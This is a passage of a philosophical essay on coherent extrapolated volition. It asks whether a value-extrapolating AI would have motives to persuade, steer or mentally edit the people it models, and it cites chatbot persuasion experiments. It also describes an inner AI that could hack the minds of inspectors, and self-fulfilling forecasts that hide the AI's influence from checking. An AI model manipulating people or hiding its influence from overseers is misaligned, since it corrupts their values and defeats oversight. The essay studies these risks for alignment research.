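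A process can go wrong without being rigged. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will learn from a coin toss which side to play and that it should try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal to losing. It is still equally likely to aim for a white win or a black win, so by their definition it has rigged nothing, but it reverses the goal because losing on purpose is easier. Similarly, an AI that picked LEEL or ELLE by tossing a coin would leave the woman's expected weight at 0.5, but her actual weight would be 0.80 or 0.20, depending on the coin.

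They therefore prefer a stronger property, which they call uninfluenceable. The values must depend only on facts the agent cannot affect, so that learning them is like learning any other fact. This comes close to the independence version of the ban. If an agent is told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it has a reason to write them itself. It loses that reason if it is told to follow the instructions that would have been there if nobody had turned it on, because writing its own message would not help it learn what those instructions were. They concede that a learning process people can modify as it runs is almost certain to be riggable.

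A CEV system that finished the extrapolation before it did anything else, and didn't care what the answer was, would have no motive to steer the people it was extrapolating. But Yudkowsky expects people's volitions to change as they grow up and make decisions, and he expects the AI to respond to those changes, so it would act while still learning what people want. An AI doing this with the aim of satisfying people as fully as possible would do better if they wanted things that were easy to provide, as Fred would if he had learned to be content with very little.

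### What persuasion experiments have found

Motive matters more because machines seem to be fairly good at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for one of 707 positions. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

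The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points relative to the control group. In two direct comparisons, conversation was 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than half a point on average. Facts, or what looked like facts, mattered much more. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to concentrate on information had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An extrapolating AI would presumably tell the truth, which should limit this kind of persuasion, but it could still choose which true claims to present and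 how to arrange them.

One of their methods is close to what an extrapolating AI would have to do. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's belief most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. CEV needs an AI that can predict how Fred's opinions will change when he hears something. Anyone with such a predictor could turn it into a persuader just by adding a rule for choosing what Fred hears.

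The experiments do not show that nine minutes with a chatbot can alter somebody's deepest values, and most of the change had faded within a month. But the participants could leave after two exchanges, and the chatbots had only one attempt at each of them. The modelled Fred can't leave, and the AI can rerun him any number of times. Anyone checking the AI should therefore ask how many courses it tried before settling on the one it reports.

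### Forecasts that come true because the AI acts on them

If the designers reward the extrapolating part of the AI only for accuracy, it may still have a motive to steer, because a forecaster can also be right by making its forecast come true. Yudkowsky wants CEV to look ahead for things that people will later value and to protect them now. He notes that CEV's output will be one of the main forces shaping that future. To predict what Fred will want in fifty years, the AI must therefore predict its own actions, which depend on what it predicts Fred will want. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still looking for a way to keep this from becoming an infinite regress.

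The AI could end the regress by looking for a forecast that stays true once the AI acts on it, but there may be several. Suppose it predicts that people will come to love life at sea. It builds them ships, their children grow up aboard, and most of the children love the sea. If it had predicted that they would come to love the mountains, it would have built mountain villages and been just as accurate. If the AI may choose between these forecasts, it is shaping living people as well as modelled ones, and checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal that influence.

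The envelope suggests asking what people would have come to want if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI couldn't influence that answer, but the answer may not be worth having. Arbital rejects simply predicting what civilisations will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would affect what they think. It adds that if the AI did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. CEV therefore specifies how people should improve. The designers can still forbid the AI to count its own future actions among the causes of what people want, and probably should, but they would still face the problem of who decides how people should improve.

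### An AI inside the model

People who spend fifty modelled years learning may well build an AI of their own. This could also happen under a proposal related to CEV, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2012. *A formalization of indirect normativity* defines an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after reflecting for a very long time in an idealised setting, with an enormously powerful computer. The real AI has to estimate that goal and pursue it. The person could use her computer to consult copies of herself or to build better tools for thinking. She could also build an AI that ended up writing the goal for her.

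An AI inside the model would be more dangerous than a preacher. It might be more persuasive, and it could also work out that it was probably part of an extrapolation and that whatever the people around it came to want would guide a superintelligence in the real world. Almost any goal would then give it a reason to influence them. It might be patient, since what matters is having the most influence at the end of the extrapolation.

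The designers could exclude AIs from the modelled future. This would constrain the modelled people, who might have good reasons to want an AI's help with difficult questions. Allowing only AIs that answer factual questions might still let those AIs sway people, since information was what worked best in the persuasion experiments. The designers could also allow an AI that follows the modelled people's own extrapolated volition, but that AI would need a model of them, and the people in its model might build another AI.

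It seems best to leave powerful AIs out of the extrapolation at first, and to include one only if changing its goals barely changes the result. The system can check this by running the extrapolation with inner AIs that have different goals and treating any difference in the results as spread. Even looking at the results may be risky. Arbital warns that the simulated future could contain hazards that directly hack the mind of anyone who inspects the extrapolation's workings. A persuader inside the model might also reach the programmers this way.

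### Deleting a worry

Sometimes the AI would edit the modelled person's mind directly. Arbital describes a procedure in which the AI extrapolates everyone, and the people who contributed to the project then vote to accept or reject the result. The AI must extrapolate everyone as though there were no vote. If a modelled person worries about the vote, the AI deletes her concern and continues.

The reason comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works best given, among other things, that others may predict her actions. A modelled woman who reasoned this way might ask for less than she wanted so that the contributors would let the result through. The contributors would then have influenced everybody's volition without voting no. Deleting her concern prevents this. The procedure similarly removes any thought the contributors have that they might do better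 by rejecting the result and getting the fallback.

So the AI alters the woman's mind to stop somebody else from influencing it. By the definitions used here, this both constrains and shapes her, since the AI blocks a thought she would have had, and does so because of what that thought would lead her to want. One defense is that the living woman has no such worry. It arises only because of the procedure, and removing it brings the result closer to what she would have wanted if nobody had planned a vote. Similarly, a pollster may hide which party paid for a survey.

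This defence works well if her worry is purely tactical. But a woman who grew up under a secret police might object on principle to unseen inspectors with a veto. That objection is a political conviction, and the AI ought to count it when it works out what she wants. If the AI deletes everything connected with the check, it may remove her main reason for opposing the project, which would benefit the people who run it.

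The deletion also seems to conflict with Arbital's definition, under which people know everything the AI knows, presumably including that the vote exists. The AI could leave the vote out of what she learns, which would be gentler than removing a thought she already has but would still withhold information from her. It might be better to extrapolate her both with and without the worry. If the two results agree, the deletion has not harmed the evidence; otherwise, the AI could leave the matter open.

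### When the model is a person

If the model is detailed enough, it may itself be a person, and the AI would be doing all this to them. Yudkowsky answers that the models must not be sentient. He points out that he can imagine people and predict roughly what they will do without creating new people in his head. No simulation could be perfect, because quantum events would make it diverge from the original, but the AI doesn't need a perfect one. For example, it might be 99 per cent sure that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on something, without knowing how any particular person would decide. Forbidding sentient models may therefore limit what the AI can learn about an individual like Fred more than about humanity as a whole.

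If the AI broke this rule, a modelled Fred could live for fifty years in a world built to find out what someone else wants, and disappear when the answer was ready. The tests for steering would make this worse because they run many versions of the same person. Presenting arguments to a modelled woman in six different orders, for example, would mean creating six women. If someone paused one of them and showed a copy of her how her hatred was forming, discarding the copy afterwards would end a life. The AI would also need a much stronger justification for deleting a worry, since it would be altering someone's mind without her permission.

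Yudkowsky doesn't say how a ban on sentient models might bias the extrapolation, but Fred's case could be an example. Fred's change of heart about Steve depends on his horror at what he had planned to do. If a non-sentient model is bad at predicting remorse, the AI may wrongly conclude that Fred would go on hating Steve, and make the same mistake about everyone else who would have felt remorse.

He also fears that the ban could keep the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. To find out what people would conclude about this, the AI has to model them thinking it over, but to do that safely it must already know which models are sentient. In 2004 he had no solution and invited readers to ask him again in a year. The programmers could start by treating every doubtful model as sentient. But a very cautious standard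 might allow only models too crude to think the question through, and then the modelled people could never discover that the programmers had been too strict.

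## Letting the person authorise the influence

The authorisation version of the ban requires an AI to ask a person before it picks her syllabus or deletes her worries. This version fits CEV better than the others do. Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI already asks whether Fred wants a desire to count, so also asking whether he wants an influence to count looks like a small addition.

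Yudkowsky's picture of extrapolation as a climb from the foothills supports the same conclusion. If the final Fred can't direct the process that leads to him, a mentor can't justify a lesson by describing the wiser Fred it will produce. The mentor needs a reason that Fred accepts before the lesson starts. But there are many lessons, and the first nine will have partly shaped the Fred who agrees to the tenth.

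### Fred and his mentor

Suppose the modelled Fred asks for a mentor to cure his hatred of Steve, who has hit Fred's sister more than once. The mentor is honest, explains each lesson in advance, and begins it only if Fred agrees.

- Fred learns how Steve's father treated him, and stops hating Steve, though he still thinks Steve should answer for what he did. He is sleeping better, and agrees to work on his anger in general.
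- Without the anger, Fred still blames people, but blame now strikes him as a cold leftover that does nobody any good. He agrees to give it up.
- What troubles him now is fear for his sister. He notices that he worries far less about strangers, and comes to see this favouritism as the root of most quarrels. He agrees to care about everyone equally and calmly.
- The serene Fred wants the AI to relieve everybody of anger, starting with those who suffer most from it. One of them is his sister, who is furious with Steve because he still hits her.

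The Fred who asked for a mentor would have refused this outright. He wanted to lose his own hatred, and would be appalled to see his sister made content with a man who hits her. Whether the serene Fred's wish belongs in Fred's volition depends on which version of Fred had to agree and what he had to agree to.

### Agreement at each step

If the rule requires each Fred to approve only the next lesson, the mentor has followed it. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a purer case. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he will still be a pacifist and can give the money to charity. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous than he is now. The original Gandhi takes five pills, the resulting Gandhi takes five more, and eventually he is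 killing people in the streets of Delhi.

If each successive version of Fred accepts a change of at most *c*, then *n* lessons can take him as far as *nc* from where he began, even though no version agreed to a change of that size. A mentor who expects Fred to refuse a large change can split it into smaller ones.

Such drift doesn't require a mentor. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagines his own extrapolation as a series of seven selves, each of whom chooses how the next will differ. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. His successors extend their concern to animals, all living things, anything worthwhile and finally everything. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

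Readers found mistakes in the series. One pointed out that deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular, and that a self who was growing more intelligent should notice this. The criticism is fair, but Armstrong offers the example only as an illustration and invites readers to substitute their own. Fred's lessons contain no mistake that obvious. The series also suggests that agreement at each step protects only weakly against bad development, whether or not an outside agent causes it.

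### Agreement to the whole course in advance

The AI could instead show the first Fred where the lessons lead and ask him to accept or refuse the whole course. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes almost exactly this. The AI would treat changing someone's values like any other action, count all the later changes it sets off among its consequences, and not take the first step unless the present person found those consequences acceptable. Fred would refuse, and his sister would be safe. The clause "knew more" also gives the AI a reason to tell him, since it presumably knows where his development leads.

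The commenter concedes that a profoundly racist person would never accept a version of himself who isn't racist, so he would never become that version. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that.

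Another reader of Armstrong's post concludes that the first Fred should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments. But by then he will no longer be the first Fred. A compromise is to correct the first Fred's factual mistakes, leave his values alone, and ask him again. This would help where people refuse because they are misinformed, as many Americans of 1800 were about black people, but not with a man who knew all the facts and still cared only about his own kind.

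Advance agreement can also be too easy to get. If Fred tells the mentor to do whatever it takes, much as the client told the hypnotist, he has authorised everything, including the treatment of his sister, without considering any of it.

### Approval in retrospect

The serene Fred is grateful for the lessons, but the mentor also shaped the judgement with which he now approves of them. Arbital argues against relying on this kind of approval with the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. The murders would still be wrong after you took the pill, so your later approval would not make it harmless. Armstrong adds that torture could probably make him accept any system of values, so he gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having developed from his own.

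The last Fred's opinion is still worth asking for, because he might disapprove. A mentor would have every chance to make him content, so if he still looked back on the lessons in horror, that would count heavily against the mentor. The AI would learn much less from his approval. Such regret also helps to keep the murder of Steve out of Fred's volition, but in that case it supports a hope that the present Fred already has. Requiring both the first and the last Fred to agree would protect the sister, but it would also keep the Americans of 1800 as they were.

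### A cap on distance

A cap would limit the total change even if each step were small. The commenter who worried about the racist suggests allowing only two or three rounds of change at first, and letting the person raise or lower the number later if his extrapolated volition approves. But two rounds could still include very large changes, and the person deciding whether to change the limit would be the one already changed.

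It would be better to cap distance in Yudkowsky's sense, but distance measures how hard a want is to explain rather than how bad it is. The serene Fred's outlook took a handful of lessons, whereas an opinion about an AI's code would take years of schooling. A cap tight enough to stop the mentor would therefore also keep Fred from learning most of what he must learn for CEV. Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would count Fred's change of heart about the murder as a short-distance volition rather than a medium one.

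Yudkowsky suggests letting medium-distance volitions decide whether to defer to very distant ones. He can imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody today could understand, but he would want a reason we could understand for doing it. This works if the halfway-extrapolated Fred is in good condition, but if the mentor has already influenced him, the mentor also influences how much further Fred is extrapolated.

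Yudkowsky's rule that distance weakens "do this" faster than "don't" seems more useful. The AI could heed the serene Fred's objection to killing Steve and still ignore his plans for his sister. The rule isn't a complete answer, because the serene Fred may also object to anyone restraining Steve, and an outside agent who understood the rule would concentrate on teaching people what to forbid.

### Ulysses and the mast

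In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Similarly, before his first lesson, Fred could tell the AI that nobody may weaken his readiness to protect his sister, whatever he says later. The mentor could then cure him of hatred, but would have to stop before the lesson on favouritism. This suits Fred better than a general cap because it protects what he cares about and lets him change as much as he likes in other ways.

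Alexander's Gandhi has the same option. He can swear to stop at five pills, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, he would rather move the limit to ten, so the vow works only if he cannot change it. Inside an extrapolation, the AI would have to enforce such a vow, constraining the later Fred on the earlier Fred's orders.

Ulysses had two advantages over Fred. He knew what the Sirens' song did, and its effect wore off, so both before and after hearing it he agreed that the crew should ignore his pleas to be untied. Fred's lessons change him permanently, and he has to choose what to protect before they begin, when he knows least, so a zealot in his position would protect his belief that sinners belong in hell.

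Yudkowsky guesses that humankind might bind itself in this way, by putting a bill of rights in the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic. The bill would hold for every later procedure, even if people changed their minds. But he doesn't want the initial dynamic to begin with any irreversible steps already taken. A vow that could be undone under the right conditions might satisfy both concerns. For example, the later Fred could lift his vow if a Fred who had developed for as long without the mentor would lift it too. The mentor's influence alone then couldn't undo the vow, but other things Fred learned could.

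### Who authorises the standard of agreement?

All these arrangements assume that the AI can tell when Fred has agreed. It has to decide whether silence counts as agreement, and whether a yes counts if Fred is exhausted or has heard only one side. So even if Fred is to choose the standard himself, the AI first needs a way to tell whether he has chosen it.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagines showing the seven selves to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the human admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little cleverer, and the AI asks him for a general rule to determine which upgrades are safe. Readers also disagreed about which step was forbidden, with one choosing the first and another the last.

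Yudkowsky accepts that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers have to supply the first procedure. He allows that different satisfactory procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and he doesn't much mind so long as people end up somewhere good to live. This is harder to accept for someone who thinks permission matters in itself, because a bad standard of agreement could also become stable and meet its own criterion.

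Armstrong suggests counting the endpoints an extrapolation can reach. If there are few, the process may be determining the outcome more than the person's original values do. He imagines ten trillion moral starting points leading to only a thousand endpoints, and thinks such a process would clearly be flawed. A commenter replies that most searches have far fewer acceptable answers than starting points. The count alone probably can't show whether the process is flawed. A more informative test would start the same Fred with several plausible standards of agreement and check whether he reaches different endpoints.

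The chain of permission has to begin with something Fred never authorised, but the AI could start from the standards he already uses to judge other people's bargains. He may think that a promise made while drunk isn't binding, or that a bride whose father threatened her did not really agree to marry. But he learned these standards on the Islets, and a harsher upbringing might have taught him that the bride's consent was valid.

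### Manufactured consent

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers someone who offers you an ornament from her shelf because she always wants other people to have what they would like. She wants this because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. The preference is her own, she endorses it on reflection, and in someone else it might be admirable. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had not offered it.

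He contrasts her with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Years of attention to the child change Holt's mind, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though injustice started the process. He thinks the way the pressure worked is what matters. The family that punished its daughter left her little room to form any other preference, whereas Holt was forced into contact with a child but could still decide what to make of it.

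Pettigrew's account distinguishes between cases where Fred says yes to his mentor. If the mentor turns cold whenever Fred speaks harshly of Steve, Fred's agreement to the next lesson counts for little, even if he agreed to be influenced this way, because the influence can take away his ability to give real consent. If the mentor has Fred spend a winter fishing with Steve and lets him draw his own conclusions, Fred's later agreement counts for a good deal more, even if he went unwillingly, because the trip can leave that ability intact.

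Holt's case may be less clear than it looks. A parent who can't give the child back has a strong motive to find the life worthwhile, which resembles the self-protection that made the other woman so generous. Directing someone's attention can also steer her, as the order of the four arguments about liberty and equality did. But the distinction at least gives the AI something to check besides the word "yes", which is whether Fred could still have disliked Steve after the winter.

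### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Some researchers hope to learn in advance what kinds of influence people welcome. Ashton and Franklin propose a recommender system that would ask users before changing their tastes, and they distinguish several things it would need to learn about users. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. If Fred hates Steve and wishes he didn't, that is a guilty hatred in their terms. A conative preference is about what one will prefer in future. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A preference-change preference is about what causes the change. Fred might be happy for long conversations to end his hatred but horrified at the thought of a drug doing so.

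They expect preferences about preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. If they are right, the AI can consult fairly stable preferences before the mentor arrives. They also point out that a system harms someone by keeping her in a preference she wants to lose, as isolation might do to Fred. But a system might also change her preferences about preferences, and the mentor's case depends on how easily it could.

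Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put limits on influence into mathematical form. A person's layered preferences at time *t* are θₜ, her beliefs are bₜ, and the state of the world is xₜ. The AI follows a policy π, which produces a whole course of events τ ending at time T. It may pursue its best estimate of her well-being only with policies that meet these conditions:

| Limit | Condition |
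|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, (xₜ, bₜ)) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for all t |
| Epistemic integrity | E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ) for every belief that influences her preferences |

The sums run from t = 0 to T. D_coh measures how far the layers of her preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, disagree about what to do. The factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) can give later conflict less weight. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the course of events when she judges it by her final preferences. Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences at time *t* under π and under a baseline policy π₀. ℰ measures factual error, and E is an expected value. Designers choose the tolerances ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max. The AI should also do more to preserve her power to shape her own future when it is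 less sure what she wants, but this limit has no formula.

None of these conditions requires her agreement. Kanwal and Tran call the limits meta-preferences, but designers impose them on everyone. Ashton and Franklin instead want to find out what each user prefers. Reflective endorsement is approval by the Fred at the end of the extrapolation, who is serene and gladly approves. He is also coherent, since the mentor removed whatever conflicted with his calm, and he believes nothing false. Only bounded influence might rule out the mentor, depending on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If an ordinary kindly tutor would have made Fred just as serene, Δ is zero and the mentor's influence is within bounds.

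Bounded influence also has two gaps when applied to an extrapolation. First, it adds up the divergence from the baseline over time, so a lasting shift of one unit counts as about 50 if the AI makes it fifty years before the end, but about 5 if the AI makes it five years before the end. CEV uses the person's volition at the end, so an AI with a fixed total allowance could change the result more by waiting, up to the limit δ_max. Second, the condition compares expected preferences, so it would register no influence from an AI that tossed a coin to choose between two opposite syllabuses.

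Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch and leave the measures and tolerances open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for some people, because discrimination, addiction or violence may already be shaping how their preferences develop.

### What the living person may refuse

The living Fred has had no lessons, and he may dislike what the modelled Fred came to want. Yudkowsky thinks that, among friends, Fred's refusal is final if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks this because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are much too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good.

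Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to superintelligences. He imagines someone giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred tells it to stop answering back and follow orders. He sees little moral difference between killing a man by giving him such a genie and shooting him. So the genie should sometimes override what Fred says.

The example supports refusing Fred's wish, since a refusal leaves him as he was. A genie that did something to Fred over his protests, because the modelled Fred had come to accept it, would need further justification. Suppose the modelled Fred is glad to have lost his hatred. The AI can reasonably refuse to help the living Fred kill Steve, but it doesn't follow that it may remove the living Fred's hatred, since the only Fred who agreed to that had already had the lessons.

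The living Fred's objection counts in CEV, since Yudkowsky gives a person's immediate decision some weight in her extrapolated volition, though her future self's predictable horror may outweigh it. He expects people's direct votes to take over as they grow wiser and their decisions come closer to their volitions. Until then, the AI has to judge how much of a refusal to attribute to immaturity.

Fred may also get no explanation. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV which argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt people. He thinks they should invent their own philosophies. If they got into the habit of asking their volitions instead, they might one day be told that they had no other way left to answer questions. He wants a CEV "that will shut up and help". This silence also protects living people from a superintelligence talking them into things, which it could presumably do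 far better than the chatbots in the persuasion experiments.

But it removes the condition that made a friend's refusal final, which was that he had heard the argument. A living Fred who hears no argument can refuse, but his refusal isn't informed. Ashton and Franklin would instead have a recommender show a user its inference that she likes 1970s musicals, so that she can correct it. That is harmless enough with musicals, but if a superintelligence told Fred that he would one day forgive Steve, telling him might help to bring it about.

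The AI could perhaps tell people what it is going to do without arguing for it. Yudkowsky hopes that a good future would run on a few background rules that people could learn, predict and use. Fred could object to such a rule without hearing the arguments for it.

Fred might also object to being extrapolated at all. Yudkowsky allows for an AI that learns to predict people and then predicts that they would not want a mere machine to predict them, in which case the attempt should end harmlessly. But by then the AI would already have predicted them against their wishes. It could accept the living Fred's objection and leave him out from the start, but other people's volitions would then decide what happened to his islands.

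## Where a limit could be placed in coherent extrapolated volition

Those other people might also decide how Fred's children grew up. Staying in the extrapolation would give Fred a say, but only one among billions. A designer who wanted to protect people's development more firmly could write a limit into the initial dynamic, build it into the rule for combining people's volitions, check the result before acting on it, or leave the extrapolated people to adopt a limit of their own. Yudkowsky chose the last option in 2004, when he refused to give CEV a bill of rights.

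### The selfish majority and the missing bill of rights

Christian Rovner, the reader who ended up calling himself a pure libertarian, was uneasy about the selfish 80 per cent of humanity that Yudkowsky imagines. They would be too selfish to vote to send themselves to hell, but they might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. People who don't care about fairness would lose nothing under that rule, so it would pass. The majority might also take away the minority's vote, or make sure the minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

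Rovner worries that the procedure doesn't rule this out. Yudkowsky replies that Rovner thinks some things are wrong whatever anyone believes, and that CEV turns them into a matter for a vote. But an AI, he argues, can learn of an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it, since it can't find the right written anywhere else. If most extrapolated people don't share the belief, they may outvote those who do. Rovner asks whether the argument has skipped a step. Yudkowsky asks whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answers that he would want it to have power over the minority themselves, but not over him. Yudkowsky points out that this would commit everyone in advance to a procedure that treats each individual separately.

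Rovner then decides that coercion is what really bothers him. Yudkowsky says that either humanity determines the outcome or the programmers do. In his view, the programmers may refuse to take part or appoint someone with an off switch, but they may not control the details. When Rovner protests that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner asks whether imposing it would mean rewiring people to want to be libertarians or making them live in a society where they can't force their will on one another, and he guesses the second. Yudkowsky answers only that it would mean making the choice for humanity. Rovner thinks he understands, but still feels uncomfortable.

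His question needed a fuller answer because the two things he describes are very different. Rewiring people shapes them, while the society he has in mind would constrain them, including by stopping them from rewiring each other. Someone can object to programmers choosing humanity's values and still want those programmers to prevent a majority from choosing a minority's values.

Yudkowsky expects the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic to have a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later procedure. He also expects the majority to say afterwards that nobody should have left those rights to a vote. He still won't write them into the initial dynamic, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

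### Error, imposition and the one-way hatch

His figure is a way of admitting ignorance. Taken literally, it means that each right has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, a list of ten rights has about a 3 per cent chance of being entirely right, while a single rule has a 70 per cent chance. The risk of error is therefore a much stronger objection to a long bill of rights than to one limit. But a ban on shaping may be harder to get right than most rights, since its four versions give different results for teachers, mothers and mentors.

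Leaving a rule out can also be an error. Yudkowsky argues that extra rules are harder to remove later than to add, and for most rules this seems right. If the first procedure leaves out a privacy rule, people who miss it can ask for it in the next. But people who would have asked for a ban on shaping may no longer want one once they have been shaped. Suppose that in each round the selfish majority has the AI turn half of the remaining minority selfish. In three rounds the minority would shrink from 20 per cent to 2.5, leaving 97.5 per cent in agreement and hardly anyone to propose the missing rule. Without a ban, then, the majority can almost immediately take the kind of irreversible step that Yudkowsky wants to keep out of the initial dynamic.

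Yudkowsky's second reason is that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world. His test is that programmers should follow the advice they would give to terrorists who were building the AI. A list of rights does badly on this test because each side would be horrified by the other's list. A ban on shaping does better. The terrorists would not want an American atheist's AI to remake their children's values, and he would not want their AI to remake his children's values, so each could sincerely recommend the ban to the other. But they would disagree about whether a religious school or a music video counts as shaping. Programmers can't avoid such choices by leaving the ban out. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and he has already decided that the modelled people should grow up together.

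The third reason is Yudkowsky's point that a collective procedure can become an individual one but not the reverse. He says he would start with individuals if only the opposite change were possible. Letting individuals pool their decisions whenever 99 per cent of them agreed would not avoid this problem, because that clause would itself be a collective procedure for everything it could change. If the clause required unanimity, it would never be used in a population of billions. So he is roughly right about which change each procedure permits.

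His claim about what is likely to happen is less convincing. A selfish majority that benefits from the collective procedure has little reason to give it up, and the people who would press it to do so become fewer each round. The argument also doesn't rule out a middle course, in which the programmers limit how the AI works out each person's volition but still combine the results collectively. This course avoids the problem that a purely individual procedure has with the six-month-old who would never grow into a human adult.

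### A limit on the process

A right not to be a slave limits the outcome, whatever people turn out to want. A ban on shaping the modelled people limits how the AI finds out what they want, so it is more like a law against bribing voters than a law about who may win. Yudkowsky accepts some limits of the second kind. He would let the AI try more than one definition of "want" to find agreement, but only if it tried very few, looked for nothing else, settled for an adequate answer, and did not force agreement where none existed. An agent who wins over a million modelled people also creates agreement that wasn't there before, so a ban on shaping could be seen as extending the last condition.

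A limit on the process therefore largely avoids the objection that the programmers are picking the winners. It is still open to the objection that they may make mistakes, because somebody has to define what counts as shaping. The limit also applies only to what happens inside the model, where selfish neighbours might win over the nice minority before the AI reads off anyone's volition. It would not stop the majority from voting for the AI to make living people selfish afterwards. To forbid that outcome, the programmers would have to write in something very like a right.

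A rule about process could cover some of these outcomes. CEV keeps extrapolating as people grow up and make decisions, so the living people of one round are the starting point for the next. If the AI has raised a generation to be selfish, its next extrapolation will begin from values it installed. A rule meant to keep the evidence sound would therefore have to protect living people from such shaping for as long as the AI intends to extrapolate from them again. The rule would lapse after the last extrapolation, which will seem far too early to anyone who thinks that shaping people wrongs them.

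A limit in the initial dynamic applies to the first extrapolation, but the people it protects could then vote for a successor dynamic without it. That may not be much of a loss, since nobody will have shaped them into dropping it. The programmers could make the limit permanent, but then any mistake in their definition of shaping would also be permanent.

### Bargaining with fanatics

A limit could also go in the rule for combining people's volitions. Arbital suggests a parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 to help someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. In the CEV version, each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. A delegate that cares intensely about one decision can use most of its influence on that decision. A small group that wants to protect animals could therefore get its way, because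 few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

A minority that strongly objected to being shaped might protect itself in the same way, if it still objected when the delegates met. Its objection would also have to outweigh the majority's preference. Arbital concedes that if 90 per cent of people got enough satisfaction from owning artificial people as slaves, they could override even a strong minority.

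Thomas Cederborg, who writes on LessWrong about which goals an AI should have, found a worse problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The delegates must bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the votes, even though no lottery takes place. This pretence is meant to stop a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else, but it also gives power to anyone whose favourite outcome terrifies the rest.

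Suppose that 1 per cent of people are fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst punishment the AI can devise. Everyone else wants a future worth +1 to each of them, and the punishment is worth −100,000. If nobody makes a deal, an ordinary person's delegate expects

0.01 × (−100,000) + 0.99 × 1 = −999.01

The delegate will therefore accept any certain outcome that is less bad than about −999, including a lesser punishment worth −900.

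The fanatics must also prefer the deal. If they cared only about the average amount of suffering, they would refuse anything milder than −999, and no deal would be possible. But Cederborg supposes that they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If they would settle for −500, any punishment between −500 and −999 is acceptable to both sides, so nearly everyone votes for such a future even though 99 per cent of them dread it.

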